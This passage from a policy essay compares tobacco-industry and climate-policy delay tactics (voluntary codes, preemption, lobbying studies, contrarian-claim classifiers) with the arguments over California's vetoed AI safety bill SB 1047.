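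Voluntary codes became a standard response to proposed laws in other countries too. *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?* (Savell, Gilmore and Fooks, 2014) describes a code that the industry wrote when Malaysia considered a ban on all advertising. In Australia, Philip Morris International developed one for use "in lobbying, to gain a public relations advantage". *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based tobacco company, as evidence that the companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them to prevent mandatory rules. After one such agreement in the UK, researchers found that children were still widely exposed to tobacco marketing.

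Low-tar cigarettes were the industry's version of the argument that technology will solve the problem. They appealed to smokers who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, the companies knew from their own research that people who switch to them compensate by taking more puffs, inhaling more deeply, covering the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers or smoking more cigarettes, and so take in about as much tar as before. The machines used in official tar tests did not reproduce this behavior. Ed Sweda of the Tobacco Products Liability Project, an anti-tobacco group, told CNN Money (2006) that roughly 80% of US smokers still used "light" brands.

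The warning on packs also helped the companies argue that smoking was a personal choice. Adults have a right to take risks, and the argument is strong when people know the risk and can stop, but the companies were undermining both conditions. A senior Philip Morris executive wrote that doubt about the science would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". The trial evidence showed that the companies designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction while publicly denying that nicotine was addictive.

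Juries nevertheless took personal choice seriously. In 1988 a New Jersey jury decided that Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, bore 80% of the responsibility for her illness. When her family's case reached the Supreme Court in 1992, the Court held that the later federal law blocked claims that companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertisements after 1969, but not claims that they had deliberately deceived smokers. The mild warning had therefore given the companies some protection against smokers' lawsuits as well as against state legislatures.

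### State laws against local laws

From the mid-1980s the industry urged states to stop towns and counties from restricting smoking. This is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, and the US fight over state AI laws is also about it. In public the industry, usually through other organisations, argued for a "level playing field" between businesses in different towns, said that owners should decide their own smoking policies, and claimed that local laws would hurt restaurants and bars. In private it worried that smoke-free laws would make smoking less acceptable and reduce sales, as Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012) report in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health*. It also had less influence over town councils than over state legislatures. Its allies often introduced a preemption bill shortly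 after the first towns in a state had restricted smoking.

A uniform state rule can protect people in towns that would never have acted. In many states, however, legislators combined preemption with a weak statewide law full of exemptions, which prevented towns from adopting stronger protections.

Mowery and colleagues compared the 18 states that had preemption at the end of 2001 with the rest, using lists of local laws and a national survey.

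| Measure, 2001 | States with preemption | States without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of local smoking laws | 34.8 | 80.8 | above 0.05 |
| Indoor workers in fully smoke-free workplaces | 69.1% | 72.4% | 0.06 |
| Current smokers who favour indoor bans | 35.6% | 44.1% | 0.02 |

The gap in local laws looks large but is not statistically significant, because states within each group vary so much. California alone had 706 local laws. The survey comparisons adjust for region, cigarette taxes, spending on tobacco control and the strength of state laws, but they come from a single point in time. A state where smoking is popular is probably more likely both to pass a preemption law and to have smokers who dislike bans. The most direct evidence of harm is a study of Oregon that Mowery and colleagues describe. State law there let towns keep existing rules but stopped others from adopting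 new ones. Nonsmoking restaurant and bar staff in the towns that could not adopt rules had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies than staff in the towns with older rules.

Following the same states over time gives a better comparison. In *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025) counted new local laws before, during and after preemption from 1999 to 2021. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws in the seven years of preemption that the study covers, and 27 did so in the sixteen years after repeal. Louisiana had none during preemption and 21 afterwards. New Jersey had three during preemption and one afterwards, but it passed a statewide smoke-free law in the year of the repeal, which left towns less to do. In their regression, preemption was associated with about 0.37 fewer localities passing laws per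 state per year (p = 0.002). The result was weaker when they used the share of localities instead of the number (p = 0.064).

The evidence makes it likely that state preemption reduced local action on smoking, but the size of the effect is uncertain. States tend to repeal preemption after opinion has turned against smoking, and some of the local laws that followed repeal came from that change in opinion rather than the repeal itself. Preemption also didn't stop all local action, since 13 localities in Washington state passed workplace laws while it was in force.

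### Internal documents and the 2006 judgment

Public statements seldom settle whether a call for more research is sincere, because sincere and insincere calls read the same. Lamb and Mattila therefore rate private documents highly. An internal document shows what someone in the company believed on a certain date, which readers can compare with what the company told the public. The Department of Justice brief contains many such pairs of internal documents and public statements.

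| Subject | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 1958: Philip Morris's research director wrote that evidence was building up that heavy smoking contributes to it. | 1967: the company's general counsel declared that nobody had found an ingredient in tobacco or smoke that causes human disease. |
| Health in general | 1962: R.J. Reynolds scientists called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". | 1984: the company described the link between smoking and disease as "an open scientific controversy". |
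| Pregnancy | 1969: a senior Philip Morris scientist told executives that a new study supported earlier findings that smoking mothers have smaller babies. | 1990: an industry booklet on children and smoking called the findings inconsistent. |

Documents about strategy are harder to attribute to poor communication than a mismatch like this, which could arise because a company's lawyer had not read its scientists' reports. In the late 1960s somebody at Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product", explaining that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. In its advice on publicity, the Tobacco Institute said that the most important stories were those that cast doubt on smoking as a cause of disease.

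Documents have limits as evidence. Each records the view of one author or department, and the government's lawyers chose the ones that helped their case. Some no longer exist. In 2004 the trial court sanctioned Philip Morris for destroying evidence, and according to the Department of Justice, the ruling faulted eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level". The documents also show that the intent behind an argument can change. The evidence that the companies knew better is mixed for 1954 but strong by the 1960s, when they were still using the same argument.

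The US government sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had run an illegal enterprise to defraud smokers. She dated the start of the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel meeting and wrote that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

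Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. She also issued no order about the future conduct of one manufacturer, Liggett, because it had admitted that smoking causes cancer and had cooperated with the authorities. More importantly for the study of delay, the judgment concerned fraud against smokers, so it doesn't show that every argument the companies made to legislators was dishonest. A claim that an advertising ban would put printers out of work, for example, might have been sincere.

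The penalties were modest. During the trial, the appeals court had ruled that the government could not use this law to recover past profits. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes an R.J. Reynolds spokesman as "gratified" that there were no very expensive monetary penalties. Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrective statements. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, they also had to keep making their internal documents from litigation public for 15 years. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the corrective statements did not reach newspapers and television until November 2017, after eleven years of appeals and negotiation over the wording.

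### How much the lobbying changed the law

Savell and colleagues made the most systematic count of the industry's arguments. They searched for studies published between 1990 and 2013 on how the industry tried to influence marketing rules, found 1,754 articles, and kept the 48 that backed their claims with verifiable evidence. They sorted the arguments into categories and counted each argument once per policy.

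| Type of argument | Times found | Most common example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule will have bad side effects | 32 | Economic losses (21), including lost jobs and tax revenue |
| The rule is illegal or excessive | 30 | It infringes the company's legal rights (20) |
| The rule is unnecessary | 13 | The industry's own code is working (5) |
| There is not enough evidence | 11 | The policy will not work (10) |

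Only one of the 86 entries is a claim that the health effects of smoking were unproven. It came from Uzbekistan, where the industry also claimed that an advertising ban would mean "the immediate demise" of domestic cigarette production. In most places the companies had moved from disputing the science to disputing the policy, although a review that starts in 1990 can't show when. Climate researchers describe a similar shift.

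Savell and colleagues checked half of the articles a second time and discussed every disagreement, but they call their counts crude. The counts depend on which campaigns researchers chose to study, and they come mostly from English-language work about rich countries. They almost certainly understate some tactics, such as payments to officials. The articles did not always record whether the policy passed, so the review cannot show which arguments worked, but it found that the industry used most of them in several parts of the world.

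Costa, Gilmore and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance*, tried to measure the effect on one law, the EU's revised Tobacco Products Directive of 2014. They used a program called Wordscores, which places a document between two camps by its vocabulary. They gave eight tobacco industry texts a score of 0 and five texts from health groups a score of 1. Each word then gets a score that depends on which side uses it more. The root "health", for example, made up 1.71% of the words in the average health text and 0.87% in the average industry text. With one text on each side, its score would be

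1.71 / (1.71 + 0.87) ≈ 0.66.

A new document's score is the average of its words' scores, weighted by how often each word appears. The researchers then stretched the scale because raw scores bunch in the middle. The European Commission's 2010 consultation paper scored 0.52, its 2012 formal proposal 0.45, and the final 2014 law 0.40. The margins of error were about 0.02 either way, and other scoring methods gave similar results.

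The vocabulary moved towards the industry's, but this doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. The root "econom" did not appear in the first document and made up 0.25% of the last, more than in the industry's submissions (0.14%). Some of that increase would probably have happened without lobbying, because the consultation paper was short and came from the Commission's health department, whereas a legal proposal needs an economic justification. Costa and colleagues could not compare the directive with a similar one that the industry had not lobbied over.

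The changes in the law are better evidence. The Commission dropped plain packaging and limits on shop displays before it made its proposal. Parliament and the member states then cut picture warnings from 75% of the pack to 65%, rejected a ban on slim cigarettes and postponed a ban on menthol. The timetable slipped by more than a year, and leaked Philip Morris papers had set out a strategy to "push" or "delay" the revision. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* (Peeters, Costa and colleagues, 2015) studied the same campaign through 28 leaked documents and 581 obtained under freedom of information rules. The companies worked for these changes and got several of them. Nobody can say how many they would have got without lobbying, because retailers, publishers and a trade union federation, some of them allied with the industry, had asked for similar things.

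### What ended the delay

Much of the delay had ended before the 2006 judgment. Liability suits and the states' claims for medical costs forced the companies to release their documents, and the first research based on them appeared in 1995. In 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. By the time of Savell and colleagues' review, researchers had produced almost 800 publications from the archive. The effects of disclosure and litigation are hard to separate, because the companies would not have opened their files voluntarily.

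By 2001, 3,292 US municipalities had restricted smoking in at least some public places or workplaces, while no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law. Mowery and colleagues suggest that local debates also changed public opinion, since support for smoke-free places tends to rise, especially among smokers, once people have lived with them. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal its preemption of local smoking restrictions. By 2011, eight others had done so at least in part, and twelve states still had preemption.

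The delay had causes besides the companies' campaign. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and many were addicted. Even in 2001, in states without preemption, 44% of smokers favoured indoor bans, compared with 78% of people who had never smoked, so legislators in the 1960s had reasons besides lobbying to avoid the subject. Governments also earned money from cigarette taxes. The 1998 settlement gave the states another financial stake in cigarette sales, because the companies' annual payments fall when sales fall.

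Nobody has worked out how many of the lost years each cause accounts for, and the causes are not independent. Some smokers would have stayed addicted whatever the companies had told them, but the companies adjusted the nicotine in cigarettes to keep them smoking. The industry also warned governments that new rules would reduce their tax revenue.

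## Climate policy, 1989 to 2026

The United Nations set up its scientific panel on climate change in 1988. A year later, oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Its members included Exxon, Shell and Ford. Tobacco companies had spent decades denying that smoking was harmful before they turned mainly to other arguments, whereas the coalition made both kinds of argument at once, claiming that the science was unsettled and that cuts would cost too much.

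The Global Climate Coalition's own advisers accepted the basic science. Andrew Revkin reported in the New York Times in 2009 that the coalition's technical committee had drafted a primer in 1995 saying that the basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". The draft also rebutted the main contrarian theories. The coalition's operating committee approved the primer only after asking the advisers to remove the rebuttal.

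The biggest fight of the 1990s was over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions limits only for rich countries. Industry groups ran advertisements against it with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. The complaint about exemptions was partly sound, because China's emissions were growing fast and rich countries could not stop warming alone. The Paris Agreement of 2015 included China and India, although it let each country choose its own target. President Trump still announced in 2017 that the United States would leave.

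President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Officials preparing for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that year wrote that its input had influenced him, though officials often flatter visiting lobbyists. The coalition closed in 2002, announcing that it had served its purpose.

### ExxonMobil and the economists

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) compared 187 of the company's documents from 1977 to 2014, including scientific papers, internal memos and paid opinion pieces in the New York Times. Of those that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted that climate change is real and human-caused. Only 12% of the newspaper pieces did, and 81% expressed doubt. One of these pieces, which Mobil ran in 1997, combined claims about evidence and cost, calling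 the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil".

ExxonMobil objected that the study mixed Exxon's research with Mobil's advertisements, although the two companies merged only in 1999. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 with a separate analysis of each company and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged firm had all misled the public. Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the warming projections that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 and found that 63% to 83% of them were accurate. Executives had called climate models unreliable even though the company had some of the better ones. The company's later advertisements emphasized consumer demand for energy, which shifted responsibility to the people who buy it.

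Benjamin Franta's *Weaponizing economics* (2022) examines a group of economic consultants whom the petroleum industry hired from the 1990s to the 2010s to estimate the cost of proposed climate policies. Franta argues that their models inflated the costs and ignored the benefits, and that politicians and advertisers often presented the results as independent. When Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, he cited an estimate of 2.7 million lost jobs from a study that two business groups had commissioned from the consultancy NERA. NERA replied that the speech had mischaracterised its work. Franta shows who paid for the estimates and who used them, but it is harder to show that they changed votes, and a cost estimate isn't wrong just because an interested party paid for it.

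### Measuring the move from denial to delay

*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) examines whether opponents moved from disputing the science to disputing the policy. It covers 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. It sorts their claims into five groups: warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, the impacts won't be bad, solutions won't work, and climate science or the climate movement is unreliable. "Solutions won't work" is roughly what Lamb and colleagues call delay.

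The researchers first asked 60 undergraduates to label paragraphs, but the students agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Thirty volunteers who write for a website that rebuts climate myths did much better. At least three of them labelled each paragraph without knowing who had written it, and the majority decided its label. The researchers used about 23,000 labelled paragraphs to train a classifier, which combined a language model with a simpler method that weighs individual words. They tested it on 2,904 other paragraphs whose labels they had corrected by hand, then ran it on about 4.6 million.

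When the classifier labelled a paragraph "solutions won't work", it was right 86% of the time, but it caught only 64% of the paragraphs that made such a claim. For attacks on the science or the movement, it was right 82% of the time and caught 75%. So for every 100 real claims of each kind, it would report about 74 policy claims (0.64 / 0.86) and 91 attacks (0.75 / 0.82). If those rates hold for the whole collection, the study understates arguments about policy more than it understates attacks. The volunteers, when shown paragraphs with no contrarian claim, recognised this only half the time.

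In the early years the think tanks gave about equal space to attacking solutions and attacking science and scientists. After 2008 they consistently gave more space to attacking solutions. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives was about to vote on a climate bill, the claim that climate policies are harmful made up over 40% of the think tanks' claims. Such claims tended to rise when a member of Congress announced a bill and again before a vote. Claims that clean energy won't work instead grew steadily and reached their highest share in 2020, while the cost of renewable power was falling sharply.

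The blogs kept attacking the science most, although a growing share of their attacks was on policy too. Among 14 think tanks with funding data, those that relied more on ten well-connected conservative donors, including the ExxonMobil Foundation, attacked science relatively more and policy relatively less. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that donors drove the shift to delay.

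Members of Congress moved in the same direction. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, applied a newer classifier to floor speeches since 1994 and matched its categories to the twelve discourses of delay. More than a third of contrarian claims were about the cost of solutions. Speeches were roughly five times more likely to challenge climate solutions after 2021 than in the mid-2000s. Denial did not fall sharply, so delay arguments added to it instead of replacing it. Party mattered far more than any other factor. The predicted chance of a contrarian claim was 9.5% in a Republican's speech and 0.77% in a Democrat's. Fossil fuel jobs in the district and campaign money from fossil fuel companies made a small difference.

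Other counts make denial's decline less clear. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identifying Partisan Framing of Climate Change* covers floor speeches from 1987 to 2017 and reports that Republicans' language became more denialist, particularly around the term "global warming". Its method looks at the words surrounding a term, not at whether a speech makes a specific claim, so the two results can both be right. The Center for American Progress' *Climate Deniers of the 119th Congress and the Second Trump Administration* lists 119 current members who publicly reject the consensus on human-caused warming, down from 123 in the previous Congress. The think tank campaigns for climate policy, but many deniers would remain even if its count is somewhat inflated.

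All these counts depend on where the researcher draws the line between a delay argument and a fair objection. Meaghan Daly and two co-authors coded a random sample of 1,075 posts by members of Congress on Twitter (now X) in 2021. As Daly explains in Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *Politicians talk climate change on X* (2026), they classed a post about the downsides of climate policy as delay if it did not also acknowledge how serious climate change is. Two coders can apply this rule consistently, but a politician could avoid the label by adding a sentence of concern, and a short post that raised only a real flaw in a bill would be classed as delay.

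### What lobbying did to the Waxman-Markey bill

The best-measured case is the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as Waxman-Markey. It would have capped most US emissions and let companies trade permits, with cuts of 17% from 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% by 2050. The House passed it on 26 June 2009, but senators abandoned their version on 22 July 2010. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

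In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated what the lobbying money achieved. They first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose, without relying on what the companies said. They used Intrade, a betting market where people could buy a contract that paid out if the United States had a cap-and-trade law by the end of 2010. A contract price of 40 cents on the dollar means traders put the chance at about 40%. Meng and Rode compared movements in this price with movements in each company's share price, after allowing for the market as a whole. For example, if a company's shares fall by 0.3% more than they otherwise would when the chance of a law rises by 10 percentage points, then going from no chance to certainty would cost the company ten times as much, or 3% of its value.

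Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, had developed this method and estimated that the bill would have cost listed firms about $150 billion, or 1% of their value. He also found that manufacturers just above the energy-use threshold for free permits did about 6% better than those just below it, a good sign that investors were reacting to the bill's details.

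Meng and Rode then matched each company's expected gain or loss to its spending in the lobbying records and found that companies with more at stake spent more. They used a model of lobbying as a contest to estimate effectiveness from this relationship. The model assumes that a company keeps spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, so comparing its spending with its stake indicates how much it could expect a dollar to change the odds of the outcome it wanted. By this estimate, likely losers, including Marathon Oil, Ford and Boeing, lobbied more effectively than likely winners such as General Electric, although the two sides spent similar amounts.

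Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that the model gave the bill a 55% chance with no lobbying, compared with 42% with it. By this estimate, lobbying lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, or about a quarter. The extra emissions if the bill failed would have caused an estimated $467 billion in damage, so the 13-point drop amounts to about $60 billion in expected damage.

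Several steps in this chain are weak. The betting market had only 143 traders and $190,000 of contracts, and one trader bought 38% of them. Meng's results held up when he dropped the days on which the two largest traders were active. However, the contract covered any cap-and-trade law, not just this one. The $467 billion figure depends on forecasts of the emissions that the bill would have avoided. US emissions fell anyway, to about a fifth below the 2005 level by 2024, largely because power stations switched from coal to gas.

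The 13-point estimate also depends on opponents having lobbied more effectively than supporters. In the 2014 paper, using a different calculation, Meng found no statistically significant difference in effectiveness between the two sides. If they were equally effective and spent similar sums, their efforts would roughly have cancelled out. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, that opponents might be better organised or better informed, but said they lacked the data to tell which.

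A broader estimate of lobbying's effect is much smaller. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008 and found that lobbying changed the chance of enactment by an average of 0.05 percentage points. Most of these policies died in committee, and nobody spent much on them. The whole energy sector spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years, a little over $1 million per policy, compared with $700 million on Waxman-Markey alone. Both estimates could therefore be about right, and the larger one should not be applied to an ordinary bill.

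Even by the larger estimate, much of the bill's failure had other causes. In the model, the bill had a 45% chance of failing with no lobbying. Senator Ted Kennedy died in August 2009 and a Republican won his seat, so the Democrats lost the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster. President Obama put health care first, the Copenhagen climate summit produced no binding treaty, and Lindsey Graham, the one Republican senator working on the bill, withdrew his support. Meng and Rode also measured lobbying as a whole, including private meetings and technical advice as well as public argument. The think tanks' claims about cost peaked in the same months, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the lobbying money.

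Meng and Rode conclude that giving more free permits to the companies that stood to lose would have reduced their reason to fight the bill and raised its chances of passing. This conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. However, the extra permits would also have made the bill more generous to polluters, and other supporters might have left as a result.

### Do delay arguments change minds?

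Lawmakers may also hesitate because voters have absorbed these arguments. Kulin and Rhodes describe their 2024 US survey in DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (2026). The argument that other countries should act first was most strongly linked to opposition to climate policy, although only about a third of respondents agreed with it. Most respondents believed that technology would play a central role, and those who did were more likely than others to support climate policy. So a belief that Lamb and colleagues list as an excuse for delay can accompany support for more government action. Kulin and Rhodes write that some of these arguments reduce support, but only an experiment could show that.

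In 2023 psychologists published an experiment with 6,816 people in twelve countries. They showed most participants 20 real Twitter posts by opponents of climate action, some attacking the science and some attacking the policies. A control group saw none. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, on people who saw the posts without a warning.

| Outcome | Effect of reading the 20 posts |
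|---|---|
| Positive feelings about climate action | −0.33 |
| Effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting | −0.24 |
| Belief that climate change is real | −0.19 |
| Ability to tell true climate statements from false ones | −0.14 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | −0.12 |

An effect of −0.33 would move someone from the median to about the 37th percentile, which is substantial for a few minutes of reading. The posts damaged feelings about climate action more than belief in climate change. The psychologists measured the effect immediately after the reading, and they measured feelings rather than support for particular policies. They also mixed denial with delay, so the result doesn't show what delay arguments do alone.

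Six other groups were inoculated, meaning they were warned about misleading arguments before seeing the posts so that the arguments would persuade them less. Each warning said that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics, and added one kind of help, such as a reminder of the scientific consensus, a frank account of the pros and cons of climate policy, or a request to think about accuracy. None of the warnings protected people's feelings, beliefs or effort by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, and for most the benefit was indistinguishable from zero. The accuracy request made people better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.17, because they spotted more of the false statements that favoured delay. Five of the six warned groups felt better about climate action than the unwarned group after the first post, but this advantage had disappeared by the twentieth.

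Earlier results were more encouraging. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, told Americans about the scientific consensus and then showed them a petition that disputed it. The petition cancelled out the effect of the consensus message, but a detailed warning beforehand preserved about two thirds of it. That warning dealt with one false claim, which facts can answer. It is much harder to prepare people for 20 different posts, or for a partly true argument, such as the claim that a carbon tax will raise fuel bills.

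### Cost, voters and free riding

Climate policy would have been slow even without organised opposition, because it requires people to pay now for benefits that arrive mostly later and in other countries. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress and has no stake in fossil fuels, estimated in 2009 that the Waxman-Markey bill would cost the average household about $175 a year in 2020, not counting any benefit to the climate. That cost was modest but real, and it would have been higher for some families than for others.

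Voters have sometimes refused to pay for climate policy, as in Washington state, where they rejected carbon pricing in referendums in 2016 and 2018. Oil companies spent heavily against the second proposal, but the first failed by a similar margin. The state legislature passed a cap on emissions in 2021, and in 2024 about 62% of voters chose to keep it. As with smoke-free laws, opposition before a law passes seems to be a poor guide to opposition afterwards. However, the French government had to abandon a fuel tax rise in 2018 after mass protests.

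The free-rider argument predicts that each country will hold back and let others bear the cost. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2020) argues that governments have not behaved this way. Several adopted climate policies without waiting for the United States or China, and the fiercest disputes were between winners and losers at home. If this is right, a treaty that bound every country would remove one argument against acting but leave most of the opposition in place. The prediction is still partly right, because governments that acted alone often shielded their export industries with free permits, so fear of foreign competition did weaken the policies they passed.

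After 2010, US presidents relied on agency rules, and in 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered subsidies but put no price on carbon dioxide. Both proved easy to undo. In July 2025 Congress cut back many of the subsidies. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. In February the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for most federal limits on them. Opponents have challenged that decision in court.

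The EU has had a carbon market since 2005, and it has a legal target of cutting net emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. In early 2026 it added a target of 90% by 2040 and allowed countries to meet part of it with credits bought abroad. The same law postponed the carbon price on heating and road fuel by a year, to 2028, after several governments objected to what it would cost households.

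## California's SB 1047 and the call to wait for evidence

Calls for more proof lost some of their force in climate policy as the evidence for warming grew. But in 2024 they were a central argument against California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), an early attempt by a US state to regulate the catastrophic risks of AI. Democratic state senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for extreme dangers and take precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked for a law based on stronger evidence. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, so the vetoed bill can be compared with the one that became law.

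### What the bill required

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The early version had a strict standard, which an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as a "positive safety determination", meaning that a developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. It is hard to prove that something is absent, and the final text asked for "reasonable care" instead. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also describes a plan for a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. Legislators replaced it with a nine-member board, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports.

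The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million. The harms at issue were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included comparable harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would have been a serious crime for a person.

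Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with any secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause one of these harms, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

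Supporters thought the bill's requirements were modest. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it contained no licensing regime. Wiener argued that the largest companies had already promised to do the safety testing it required.

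### The case for waiting

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, argued in a detailed letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the bill relied on tools that nobody had yet built (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Without standardised evaluations, a developer could not be confident about whether a model was capable of causing a critical harm, but could still be liable for getting the answer wrong. Roll Call (2024) reported that she and seven other California Democrats in the House made the same point to Newsom on 15 August. This is a sound worry about a rule that penalises people for failing to foresee something. It applies much less to a duty to publish test results, because outsiders can learn from the results of a weak test and can see that the test was weak.

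Lofgren also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, but ample evidence that AI spreads misinformation and discriminates. Wiener replied that California takes its bills one at a time and listed nine others on AI, most of them about deepfakes, discrimination or deceptive election material. Newsom signed over a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto, so attention to catastrophic risk does not seem to have kept the state from addressing other harms.

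Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still opposed the bill after the Assembly amended it. They argued that the federal government should prevent AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them, since a model released in another state would reach California over the internet anyway. This is a good argument about biological weapons, but it doesn't work for cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

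Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin are no better than a library's, restricting the chatbot achieves little. The argument applies to any AI law, but SB 1047 already contained a version of it. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and its early text counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The disagreement was about who should measure marginal risk, and when. Wiener wanted developers to do it before they released a model, while Casado wanted the answer before legislators passed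 a law. a16z later asked for the same thing in federal law in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*. "Understanding" marginal risk is not a numerical threshold, so it is hard to tell when anybody has met it.

According to Fortune (2024), Casado said at a conference in December 2024 that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased and should not drive the conversation, but that he had been driving it on SB 1047.

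The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can check its estimates against past car crashes, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction through AI this way, because there are no past cases. An expert's "10%" is therefore an opinion that looks like a measurement. This is a sound objection to putting such a probability into a formula, as in the worked example on waiting. But a legislator who decides to wait because the chance is small is relying on an estimate too. The objection also has limited force against SB 1047, which covered harms starting at $500 million of damage, far short of extinction.

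Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. They also favoured registering models, testing them and reporting incidents, so a legislator who agreed with them could still vote for a reporting law.

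Some of the opposition was cruder. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a technology trade group and its allies, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, which is the argument that rules should fall on users. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* quotes one of the industry group's directors as saying that legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies", a claim closer to denial than to delay.

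### Mistakes about the bill

Several of the opponents' claims about the bill's text were wrong. Lofgren wrote that developers would have to add "kill switches" that let them turn off a model at any time, and that no entrepreneur would therefore want to build a product on such a model. The shutdown duty covered only models that the developer controlled, so a company that had published a model for anyone to download did not have to be able to switch off other people's copies.

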